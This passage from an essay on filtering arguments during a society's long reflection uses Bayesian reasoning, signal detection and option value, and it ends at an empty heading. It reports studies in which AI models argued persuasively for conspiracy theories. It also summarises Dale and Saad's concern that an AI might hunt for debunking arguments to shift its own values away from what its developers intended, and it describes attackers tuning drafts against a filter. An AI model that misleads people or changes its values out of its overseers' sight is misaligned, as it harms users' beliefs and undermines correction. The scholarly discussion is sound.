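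Most people who write to Tomas are not adversaries. But if one in ten of the false claims he hears comes from someone who has searched in this way, and everyone else sends the first argument they think of, false claims will convince him about 10.4 percent of the time. A convincing argument should then raise his confidence in a claim to only about 8 percent, instead of 48. A few adversaries can therefore remove most of the value of honest arguments, even those for true conclusions. Ines could recover some of that value by showing that she hadn't picked her argument from 300 drafts, if Tomas had any way to check.

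### An AI that argued both sides

Researchers can measure how convincing false claims are compared with true ones, at least where someone can check the facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so the AI was nearly always on the right side when it argued against a theory.

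In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards gave similar results. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it.

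These averages support Alexander's premise, but large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the true side. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 percent of the people who heard the case against the theory and 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. If only a shift that large counts as being convinced, the ratio is about 2.3, which would raise a 1 percent prior to a little over 2 percent. Even that ratio may overstate the true side's advantage, because belief started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise.

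In the third experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its case for the conspiracy now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its case against still lowered belief by 11. The increase was smaller partly because in 15 percent of conversations the model did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. The instruction made false claims less convincing and left true ones about as convincing as before, which is how a rule of debate can raise the ratio in Bayes' formula.

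In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to. It usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Newer models have replaced all four, but the contrast shows that developers can build a capable model that favours the truth in such debates, though they don't always do so.

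The remaining 4.6 points, which Costello and colleagues attribute to misleading uses of true statements, matter more for philosophy. A rule requiring accuracy would do much less to protect Tomas, since Ines's message contains no false statements.

After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging evidence for answering bad arguments rather than hiding them. But the researchers had told participants which AI to trust, and participants never heard a reply to the rebuttal. Alexander was also sure that Velikovsky was wrong after one round of rebuttals, so a reply might have changed participants' minds again.

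### Knowing in advance that the argument is wrong

Alexander ignores arguments because he distrusts his own judgement. In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke showed how someone might reach the same policy through confidence. Suppose Tomas knows that his promise still binds him, and he wants above all to avoid false beliefs. Any evidence that the promise no longer binds him is evidence for something false, so it is misleading. He should therefore resolve now that no future evidence will change his mind.

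Each step of Kripke's argument looks harmless, but the conclusion is absurd. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, gives the example of a man who knows that his bike is chained to a fence in his backyard. By Kripke's reasoning, the man should resolve to ignore the police if they call to say they have found it on the edge of town.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the standard reply, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the police have called, the man no longer knows that the bike is in his yard, so he no longer knows that their evidence is misleading. Kripke answered that a quick-thinking dogmatist would avoid the evidence in advance, perhaps by not answering the phone. Harman's reply also helps little when the evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still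 know it after a run of heads, but ignoring the run altogether would be dogmatic.

Borges thinks the real puzzle is the resolution, made in advance, to ignore contrary evidence, which Harman's reply doesn't address. On his view, people who know something can't rationally treat evidence against it as misleading unless they also know that they know it, and even that may not be enough. This seems right, and it is a demanding condition for a philosophical belief to meet. A society that made a thousand-year pledge and then blocked every argument against it would be Kripke's quick-thinking dogmatist, and later generations would not even know that anyone had made those arguments.

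Knowing where evidence comes from can justify ignoring it, which the truism about misleading evidence could not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an auditor who foresees that someone will hand over a biased list of facts, and who ignores the list when it arrives. A filter could be justified in the same way if its designers had good evidence that a source selects its arguments to mislead. Being sure that the conclusion was wrong would not by itself give them that evidence.

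Discarding evidence can also make people too sure of themselves. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets, and discounted those whose results fell too far from the plausible range. In 1978, a historian of science found in Millikan's notebooks how much contrary data he had left out. The philosopher Rachel Fraser sees a vicious circle in using strong evidence to discard weak evidence and then becoming more confident because the remaining evidence agrees. Someone could defend Millikan by comparing him to a person who completes a jigsaw and removes the stray pieces of another puzzle. But a society that blocks arguments against its pledge will find after a century that almost every argument it has heard supports the pledge. That agreement is no evidence for the pledge, though people who don't know about the blocking may take it as proof.

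### Fantl's closed mind and Mill's reply

*The Limitations of the Open Mind*, by the philosopher Jeremy Fantl, gives the fullest defence of ignoring arguments. Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't say where it goes wrong. Almost everyone agrees that a person can sometimes still know that the conclusion of such an argument is false. Someone who can't find the error in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still knows that 1 doesn't equal 0, and people who can't answer Zeno's paradoxes still know that things move.

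Fantl extends this to controversial beliefs about politics, religion and ethics. Clever people work on both sides of any controversy, so even if you know the truth about one, you should expect that somebody could produce an argument against it that you can't fault. Meeting such an argument is then no great surprise, and unsurprising evidence proves little. He writes Bayes' rule from the believer's side:

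chance that the argument is misleading, given that it looks flawless = chance that it looks flawless if misleading × chance that it is misleading ÷ chance that it looks flawless

If misleading arguments of this kind are at least as likely to look flawless to Tomas as arguments of this kind in general, he should remain at least as sure as before that Ines is wrong. This applies Alexander's point about the ratio to something Tomas starts out knowing.

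Fantl argues that Tomas need not distrust his own arguments as much as Ines's, because people judge some kinds of evidence better than others. If Tomas's belief rests on evidence he handles well, and Ines's argument relies on methods he can't reliably judge, he may discount her argument and keep his belief. Oddly, this means an amateur can keep knowledge that an expert would lose. Someone who knows no statistics may dismiss a statistical argument that ought to worry a statistician who can't find a flaw in it.

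Fantl thinks academic writers should present the opposing case in full, partly because doing so teaches readers how to judge the writer's own argument. If Ines taught Tomas the literature on personal identity, including the best objections to her view, he would lose his excuse for dismissing her. Fantl also warns that finding a flaw may prove less than it seems to, because people readily find flaws, real or imagined, in arguments they dislike.

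Fantl concludes that someone who knows an argument is misleading usually shouldn't approach it with an open mind. Often they shouldn't discuss it with a closed mind either, because this would be insincere, disrespectful or useless. The weak point is the requirement of knowledge, which people can wrongly think they meet. Most respectable people in ancient Athens would have said they knew that slavery was natural. Fantl can reply that they didn't know it, because it was false, but this doesn't help someone designing a filter, who has to decide what to block without knowing which of a society's certainties are true.

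In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. One could object that governments act on fallible beliefs every day, and that banning a harmful opinion needs no more certainty than fighting a war. Mill replied, in a passage Fantl quotes, that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from "assuming its truth for the purpose of not permitting its refutation". He thought people are justified in acting on their opinions only if others are completely free to contradict them.

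Mill was writing about silencing people, while Alexander and Fantl mainly defend not listening to them, so their positions are closer than they look. Alexander can trust the professors without listening to their critics because the critics are free to attack them and other experts do listen and can judge the attacks. Likewise, it is fairly reasonable for Tomas to ignore Ines if competent people are considering her argument and would tell him if it held up. If a filter also keeps her argument from them, he has no good reason to rely on their opinion of it.

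However, Mill's answer works only if open debate favours the truth, at least among people who know the subject. If false arguments convinced everyone as easily as true ones, an opinion might survive a thousand debates only because its defenders were eloquent. The conspiracy experiments suggest that truth's advantage depends on the rules of debate. Truth had no advantage on average when the AI was free to lie, but a clear one when the AI had to be accurate. Nobody has run a comparable test on moral philosophy.

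### When free evidence does harm

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a result that seems to show one should always listen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, gathering evidence maximises expected value if doing so uses negligible resources. Someone who looks at the evidence can still do what they would have done without it, and will do something else only if the evidence makes that look better. So, averaged over everything the evidence might turn out to be, the best choice after looking is worth at least as much as the best choice before.

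Suppose that if Tomas breaks the pledge, he gains 10 units if old promises have lapsed and loses 10 if they haven't. If he keeps it, he gains and loses nothing. He initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that old promises have lapsed. If he has to choose now, breaking the pledge has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so he keeps it.

Suppose he hears an argument that convinces him 90 percent of the time if promises have lapsed and 10 percent of the time if they haven't. Being convinced raises his probability that they have lapsed from 20 to about 69 percent, so he breaks the pledge. The expected value of listening is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is better than 0.

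Next, suppose an adversary has selected the argument, so that it convinces Tomas 90 percent of the time whether or not promises have lapsed. If he knows this and can act on it, he still puts the chance that they have lapsed at 20 percent, keeps the pledge and loses nothing by listening. If he still reacts as though false arguments convinced him only 10 percent of the time, listening is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = −5.4, so he would do better not to listen. Good's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that people revise their beliefs by the correct probabilities, whereas Tomas will predictably believe too much.

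The philosopher Bob Beddor uses Good's theorem to argue that it is irrational even to plan to avoid counterevidence, because it would be irrational to ignore it later. This is a good argument for someone who will respond to the evidence correctly, but it has much less force for someone who has good reason to expect to respond incorrectly, as Alexander did after encountering cranks' arguments.

Tomas has a third choice: he can bind himself before he listens, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If Tomas can make it impossible to break the pledge for a year after hearing the argument, he can listen, discuss it with others and see whether it still convinces him. How long he should wait depends partly on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. If the main danger is acting on a bad argument, delay can prevent much of the harm without keeping the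 argument from anyone.

### Arguments for drastic changes of value

Phil Goetz's essay *Reason as memetic immune disorder* gives a reason to be wary even of arguments that follow correctly from what a society already believes. He thinks every culture contains dangerous ideas along with "antibodies", the attitudes and blind spots that stop people from acting on them. People who grow up in a religion learn which commandments they can ignore, while new converts sometimes try to obey them all. Reasoning can strip away the blind spots and leave the dangerous idea in place. (One reader offered a simpler explanation for zealous converts, which is that changing religion takes zeal to begin with.)

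One of Goetz's examples shows the difficulty. Americans believed that all people are equal, but large blind spots, which were also antibodies, kept them from freeing their slaves or letting women vote. Goetz suggests being very careful when you disagree with everyone around you, and treating disgust at your own conclusions as a warning. He admits that most people are already too careful about disagreeing. In a slaveholding town, both tests would have counted against abolitionism.

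Evolutionary debunking arguments are a concrete example of the problem, because they recommend drastic changes of value and serious philosophers defend them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe the reasoning as follows: natural selection did much to shape our values but does not track moral truth, so those values are unjustified. They compare this to learning that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Debunking arguments can be local, targeting particular values such as retribution or the preference for one's own species, or global, targeting a whole domain such as all of morality.

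Deferring to experts gives no answer here, because they disagree about whether these arguments work. Another serious problem is that people can choose which values to debunk. Dale and Saad note that a sophisticated reasoner can easily generate new debunking arguments, and worry that an AI system might seek out the ones that would change its values in a direction it preferred. People could do the same. Almost any human value has a plausible evolutionary history, so someone who dislikes retribution can debunk it without applying the same argument to mercy. An argument that traces the preference for one's own species to tribal instincts might equally be used against special concern for friends and family. Tomas should be less persuaded by an argument debunking one value if he could have written an equally good one against most of the others.

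What Kripke's dogmatist knows helps him less than usual against a debunker, who offers no direct evidence that cruelty is acceptable but attacks people's reasons for thinking they know that it isn't. The debunker is therefore disputing whether people meet Borges's condition, that they must know that they know. Fantl thinks that a belief's obviousness can sometimes be a source of knowledge, and his amateur could dismiss the evolutionary biology as too technical to judge. But the debunker claims that evolution would have made these values feel obvious whether or not they were true.

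Another defence applies to global arguments, which threaten a large part of what people believe. Dale and Saad say that conservative rules for changing one's mind may justify rejecting such an argument and keeping the beliefs. This is sensible, because a philosophical argument is often more likely to contain a subtle mistake than the beliefs it attacks are to be all wrong, but the defence counts most heavily against transformative ideas.

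Dale and Saad mainly consider how a powerful AI system would respond to debunking arguments. They think it should err towards changing its values too little, as long as humans can correct it later. Their reason is that a bad response could make almost any safe AI dangerous, while even aPROPER response would not make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from small mistakes but must not adopt goals that would ruin that life. The same reasoning applies to a society in long reflection, provided that the arguments it rejects today remain available to people who might later see their merits.

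To put this into practice, they propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They suggest testing it by showing the members fabricated evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. Under a consensus rule, one vote against would stop the killing. However, the members might all make the same mistake, especially if they came from the same underlying model.

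They reject the simpler plan of keeping debunking arguments away from AI systems. The premises are scattered through the systems' training data, and a capable system could assemble the argument itself. A system that first met the argument after training might change its values when its developers least expected it. It might also notice the gap, reason that nobody would hide the argument unless it justified a change of values, and change its values for that reason. Citizens could reason the same way about a filter. If they think a censor is twice as likely to hide a debunking argument that works as one that doesn't, then by Bayes' rule, learning that the censor has hidden one should double their odds that it works, even before they read it.

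## How strict a filter should be

Tomas's filter estimated a slightly more than even chance that someone had captured Ines. Whether that was enough to justify blocking her message depends on how many messages like hers are honest and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical method for weighing these factors. The John Templeton Foundation traces it to a 1947 memorandum on radar by Jess Marcum, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. Researchers have since applied it to eyesight, medical diagnosis and airport baggage checks.

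### Strictness and discrimination

Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a radiologist looking for tumours in lung scans. Some healthy lungs look odd and some tumours are faint, so a doctor determined to catch every tumour will also send healthy people for surgery. Two doctors with the same training can judge the same scan differently because one is more afraid of missing a cancer and the other of operating needlessly, though a second scan would help them both.

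Suppose a filter combines everything it detects about an argument into one number, a suspicion score. Bad arguments (those that are manipulative or badly mistaken) tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. For simplicity, assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, and that both curves are equally wide. Set the average score of sound arguments at 0 and let one unit be one standard deviation, so that about two thirds of sound arguments score between −1 and 1.

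The filter blocks every argument that scores above its threshold, so a lower threshold makes it stricter. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of sound and bad arguments, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If sound arguments average 0 and bad ones average 2, with a spread of 1, d′ is 2. A threshold of 1 then blocks 84 percent of bad arguments and 16 percent of sound ones. Lowering it to 0 blocks 98 percent of bad arguments, but also half of the sound ones.

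Each threshold gives one such pair of percentages. The filter's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the pairs, with the share of sound arguments it blocks on the horizontal axis and the share of bad arguments it blocks on the vertical axis. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve. Better discrimination moves the curve closer to the top left corner, where a filter would block every bad argument and no sound ones. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that the area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad argument scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

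A d′ of 2 may be too optimistic. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested three fairly small language models on misinformation and found areas under the ROC curve between 0.67 and 0.76, or a d′ of roughly 0.6 to 1. Most of the defences it tried changed the models' strictness more than their discrimination. Larger models would probably do better, at least on questions of fact.

Counting the attacks a filter stops is not enough to measure how well it separates manipulative arguments from sound ones. Heeger gives the example of a Boston commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases and found that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader concluded that patients sue too rarely, but that doesn't follow without knowing how many sued in the other 9,900 cases.

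A stricter filter can also be worse at separating true claims from false ones. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a study in which Americans judged political claims. The participants were much more reluctant to share claims than to call them true. They distinguished true claims from false ones well when asked about truth, but no better than chance when deciding what to share.

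### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an argument arrives with a certain score. Blocking it does harm only if it is sound, and admitting it does harm only if it is bad. The filter should therefore block it when

chance it is bad × cost of admitting a bad argument > chance it is sound × cost of blocking a sound one

How strict the filter should be depends on the ratio between the harm of blocking a sound argument and the harm of admitting a bad one, where harm means how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the filter should block anything more likely to be bad than sound, and Ines's message is just likely enough to be bad to be blocked. If blocking a sound argument is 49 times as harmful as admitting a bad one, the filter should block only what is at least 98 percent likely to be bad, and her message gets through easily.

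Applying Bayes' rule to the score turns this inequality into the one that Landy derives. The filter should block the argument when

chance of this score if bad ÷ chance of this score if sound > (share sound × cost of blocking a sound argument) ÷ (share bad × cost of admitting a bad one)

Call the right-hand side R. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, and with two bell curves of equal width it is e^(d′x − d′²/2) at score x. It rises steadily with the score, so the rule reduces to a single threshold:

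threshold = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second moves the threshold up or down according to the shares and the harm from each kind of error, which can have opposite effects. In Landy's example of airport security, bombs are so rare that a screener has reason to suspect very few bags, but missing one would be so terrible that the screener also has reason to suspect many.

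### A thousand arguments

Suppose a society in long reflection receives 1,000 arguments about its pledge, of which 20 are sound and 980 are bad. That proportion is quite possible if machines produce thousands of arguments and nobody checks them for anything except persuasiveness. Let d′ be 2 and the two mistakes be equally harmful. Then R is 20 ÷ 980, or about 0.02, its natural logarithm is −3.89, and the best threshold is 1 − 1.95 = −0.95.

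At that threshold, the filter blocks about 17 of the 20 sound arguments and admits about 2 of the 980 bad ones. That is about 18 mistakes, only slightly fewer than the 20 it would make by blocking everything unread. Its operators could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy even though the society heard only three of the 20 sound arguments it needed.

If blocking a sound argument does 49 times as much harm as admitting a bad one, R is exactly 1 and the best threshold is 1. The filter then blocks about 3 sound arguments and admits about 156 bad ones. It makes nearly nine times as many mistakes as the stricter filter but does much less harm, about 311 units compared with about 813, where one unit is the harm of admitting one bad argument. Readers have to reject more bad arguments themselves, because only about one in ten of the arguments that reach them is sound.

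Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, found the same conflict between accuracy and benefit. In one of their simulations, a false alarm subtracted 15 points and a miss subtracted 1. The most accurate threshold was right 84 percent of the time, but the threshold that scored the most points was right only 82 percent of the time.

The results for the same 1,000 arguments with weaker and stronger filters are as follows.

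| d′ | Cost of blocking a sound argument, relative to admitting a bad one | Best threshold | Sound arguments it blocks (of 20) | Bad arguments it admits (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.39 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.50 | 6 | 302 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.95 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 49 | 1.00 | 3 | 156 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.03 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 49 | 2.00 | 0 or 1 | 22 |

If blocking a sound argument and accepting a bad one are equally harmful, the weakest filter does best by blocking practically everything. Lynn and Barrett explain why weak discrimination calls for extreme thresholds by describing someone walking barefoot through a cluttered room. The person walks more slowly in the dark, although there are no more objects on the floor and stepping on one hurts no more than before. A society with a poor filter and few sound arguments might likewise conclude, logically, that it should stop listening, but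 it needs a better filter. With the two errors still weighted equally, doubling d′ from 2 to 4 saves about 14 of the 20 sound arguments without admitting any more bad ones, which no change of threshold could do.

### Why transformative ideas do worse

These figures make no distinction between kinds of sound argument, but transformative ideas probably look more suspicious than the rest, for the same reasons Ines's message did. A filter that learns from experience may also start to penalise novelty. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, note that false news tends to be more novel and surprising than true news. Novelty is therefore a useful warning sign on average, but a filter that relies on it is more likely to reject new ideas that are right.

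Suppose that transformative ideas score 1 on average, while ordinary sound arguments score 0, with the same spread. A threshold of 1 then blocks half of the transformative ideas but only 16 percent of the ordinary sound arguments. The stricter threshold of −0.95 blocks 97 percent and 83 percent, respectively. The filter's d′ is still 2 for bad arguments and ordinary sound ones, but only 1 for bad arguments and transformative ideas, so a bad argument outscores a transformative idea only 76 percent of the time.

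The average error rate would hardly reveal this. A threshold of 1 blocks 16.2 percent of all sound arguments if one in a hundred is transformative, and 15.9 percent if none are. To notice the difference, an auditor would need a very large sample and a way to know which arguments were sound.

A test built from arguments that everyone now accepts would be even worse. The case against slavery was once transformative, but a filter trained on modern writing would presumably score it near 0. Such a test would show that the filter treats transformative ideas well once they are no longer controversial, which is a poor guide to how it will treat the next one.

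Relaxing the threshold from 1 to 2 reduces wrongful blocking but widens the relative gap between transformative ideas and ordinary sound arguments. At a threshold of 2, the filter blocks 16 percent of transformative ideas and 2.3 percent of ordinary sound arguments. A transformative idea is then seven times as likely to be wrongly blocked as an ordinary sound argument, up from about three times at a threshold of 1.

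Raising a single threshold to protect transformative ideas also admits more bad arguments. Suppose that 2 of the 20 sound arguments are transformative, that blocking an ordinary sound argument still does 49 times as much harm as admitting a bad one, and that blocking a transformative one does ten times as much harm as blocking an ordinary one. The best single threshold then rises to about 1.73. It blocks 23 percent of transformative ideas and admits about 387 bad arguments, more than twice as many as a threshold of 1.

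An obvious remedy is a more lenient threshold for arguments that challenge basic beliefs. How well it would work depends on whether bad arguments of that kind also look more suspicious than other bad arguments. If they do, and score 3 on average instead of 2, a threshold of 2 for this group blocks 16 percent of its sound arguments and admits 16 percent of its bad ones. In that case, the filter was too strict with radical arguments but could judge them as well as any others. If the bad ones still average 2, the same threshold admits half of them.

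Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles on how people judge news, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations, but were no worse at telling which of those stories were true. Gawronski and colleagues call this pattern myside bias, in which people apply a stricter standard to claims that conflict with their beliefs. If a person or a filter has only that fault, adjusting the standard could correct it.

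However, somebody could check the true and false headlines in these studies by ordinary methods, whatever the reader's politics. A transformative idea challenges some of the standards by which people judge ideas, so it may lack the features that would distinguish it from a bad argument. A separate threshold is probably still worth having, but it seems likely to let transformative ideas through only if it also lets through many more bad arguments.

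### Unknown shares, disputed costs and adaptable attackers

Anyone who wants to use the rule has to estimate what share of arguments are bad. Even for news, which researchers have studied closely, the answer depends heavily on the definition. For *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, Borel and Rothschild (2024) interviewed two researchers who disagree about the danger, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Both cited estimates that fake news in the narrow sense makes up 1 to 5 percent of the news people consume. Van der Linden added that fake and misleading material together may make up 20 or 30 percent of what people see in their feeds on a subject such as health.

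Suppose d′ is 2 and blocking a good item is as bad as missing a bad one. If 1 percent of items are bad, the best threshold is 3.3, which catches only about a tenth of them. If 30 percent are bad, the best threshold falls to 1.42, which catches 72 percent of them. The same filter could therefore block very little or quite a lot, depending on what its designers count as misinformation.

The two researchers also disagree about how much harm misinformation does. Van der Linden points to patients who refuse cancer treatment and elections decided by a few percentage points. Mercier replies that attempts at mass persuasion rarely change many minds, and he worries more about the correct information that people reject. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, modelled a population that accepts 60 percent of reliable news and 30 percent of misinformation,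 when misinformation makes up 5 percent of the news. Their score was the amount of reliable news people accept minus the amount of misinformation they accept. In their simulations, ending all acceptance of misinformation raised the score about as much as increasing acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. Calculating directly from their starting values gives about 1.6 points, which hardly weakens their argument.

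Their model leaves out the possibility that a few false items do extraordinary damage. It also depends on misinformation being rare, whereas 98 percent of the arguments in the pledge example are bad. The share of bad arguments depends heavily on what the filter screens. Almost everything a machine drafts may be bad, while most letters between old friends are probably honest.

The harm done by a filter's mistakes is harder to estimate for moral arguments than for news. If an idea would overturn a society's values, people have to use those same values to judge how bad it would be to block it. Blocking an idea does less harm if somebody will review the decision later than if the block is permanent, so the right threshold also depends on what happens to blocked arguments.

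Human reviewers may not follow the rule even when they know how common sound arguments are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Landy reports that people typically move their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, this would help the 20 sound arguments, because reviewers would stop short of −0.95. But people also tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment on visual search in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers looking for 20 sound arguments among 1,000 might also tire of the search and miss some.

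If a filter succeeds and attacks become rare, the rule calls for a higher threshold, but reviewers may start to count milder things as attacks. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect of this kind. As clear symptoms became less common among the cases they judged, people began to count symptoms as mental illness that they would otherwise have excluded.

It is also doubtful that the two bell curves are equally wide. Landy shows that if one group varies more than the other, the curves cross twice and the best rule has two thresholds. Suppose bad arguments still score 2 on average but have twice the spread of sound ones, because some attackers are clumsy and others very careful. When R is 1, the filter should block scores above about 1.24 and below about −2.57. An argument that looks so innocent is more likely to come from a careful attacker than from an honest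 author. Few designers would think to block arguments for being too reassuring, and honest authors would struggle to know what to do about it.

The model's most serious flaw is that it treats the scores of bad arguments as fixed, when attackers can change what they send. Lynn and Barrett write that game theory accounts for other people's responses but tends to ignore uncertainty in the signals themselves. A filter for arguments must account for both. With a threshold of 1 and a d′ of 2, a single bad argument has a 16 percent chance of getting through. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can test ten drafts in private and send one that passes. If the drafts' scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82 percent.

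To bring that attacker's chance back down to 16 percent, the society would have to lower the threshold to about −0.12. The filter would then block 55 percent of ordinary sound arguments and 87 percent of transformative ideas from honest authors who send their first draft.

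## Which mistakes can be undone over a long reflection

The threshold rule treats every decision about an argument as final. A society with centuries ahead of it can also hold an argument back, learn more and decide later. The value of waiting depends on which mistakes the society could still correct. Economists worked out the basic way to calculate this value in the 1970s, for decisions about wild land.

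### The value of waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. If people leave it alone now, they can still develop it later, but they can't undo the development. When they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, called option value, because they will still be able to act on what they learn.

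Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for two periods. An analyst who ignores learning works out the average result of each later choice and takes the better one. An analyst who allows for learning finds the best choice in each possible case and then takes the average. So

option value = average of the best later choices − best of the average later choices

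As in Good's theorem about free evidence, the result is never negative. Fisher says that generations of analysts, himself included, ignored learning anyway.

Suppose a society acts on an idea as soon as its filter admits it. If the idea is sound, the society gains 10 units, and if it isn't, the society loses 100 for good. Alternatively, the society can hold the idea for a later review that will settle the question conclusively. Waiting costs 1 unit if the idea is sound and nothing if it isn't. For an idea that is 80 percent likely to be sound, the expected values are

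admit now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

hold for review: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

If the idea is 95 percent likely to be right, admitting it now is worth 4.5 and holding it is worth 8.55. The society does better by waiting, even though the evidence it already has would justify adopting the idea.

Without the review, the society could still adopt the 95 percent idea later on the same evidence, for an average gain of 3.55. The review raises this to 8.55, so the option value is 5. Waiting itself reduces the average gain by 0.95, which leaves a net benefit of 4.05 from holding the idea instead of admitting it now. Economists have used "option value" for both the 5 and the 4.05. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that one definition measures the value of learning to someone who has waited, and the other measures the net benefit of waiting.

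According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), firms should follow a corresponding rule and make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected information is worth. By that rule, the society should admit an idea at once only if it is more than 99 percent likely to be sound.

If the review never comes, holding an idea is worth 0, the same as blocking it. That is still better than admitting the 80 percent idea, but the society loses the 4.5 units it could expect from admitting the 95 percent one. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting and can still act afterwards. Holding the 95 percent idea is better than admitting it only if the review has at least a 53 percent chance of taking place.

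The review also has to be fairly reliable. If it is equally good at recognising sound and bad ideas, it must be right more than about 74 percent of the time for following its verdict on the 80 percent idea to be better than keeping the idea out for ever. Nobody knows whether a review of moral arguments could do that well.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, but a society might try an idea in one city first. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the result usually also holds when people can choose how far to go. People who expect to learn more, they say, should choose an option closer to the one that leaves them the most freedom later. But these models assume that the information arrives whatever people decide. A society might be able to find out whether a moral idea works only by letting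 some people live by it. If so, blocking the idea everywhere would also prevent the society from getting that evidence.

### The case for strictness

Holding is the better choice in the example mainly because the loss of 100 is permanent. People can reconsider a blocked idea later, but a bad idea, once accepted, may stop them from ever wanting to reconsider it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes several ways this could happen. If people become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely, someone who is deceived by a religious teacher could choose to want to obey him, and to keep wanting to. Parents and AI developers might also give the next generation whatever convictions are popular at the time.

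A government could also use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work humans can, to enforce a constitution. It would give the AGI the goal of upholding the constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places so that nobody could destroy it. Leaders with a weak hold on power might make their rule permanent in stages, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for only ten years, but use them to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. This implies that a society could lose the chance to undo a regime long before anyone has the technology to make one permanent.

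If Ines's argument about promises is wrong but enough people accept it, the ships will leave to settle other star systems. MacAskill thinks these may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Even if someone refuted Ines fifty years later, the settlers would have little reason to come home.

But the launch is the irreversible step, and the society could bind itself to delay it, as Tomas could bind himself before listening. So in Ines's case, option value is only a weak reason to block the argument. It is a stronger reason when hearing an argument could itself leave people unwilling to reopen the question, as with the teacher's disciple. Ordinary persuasion rarely does this so completely, though the risk would be greater in a society whose members could rewrite their own preferences.

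People can also try many ideas and later drop them. If adopting a bad idea does only 2 units of harm because people can abandon it, admitting the 80 percent idea now is worth 7.6 units, slightly more than the 7.2 from holding it. A filter that treats every radical idea as a possible catastrophe will therefore hold back some that the society could safely have tried.

### How a block becomes permanent

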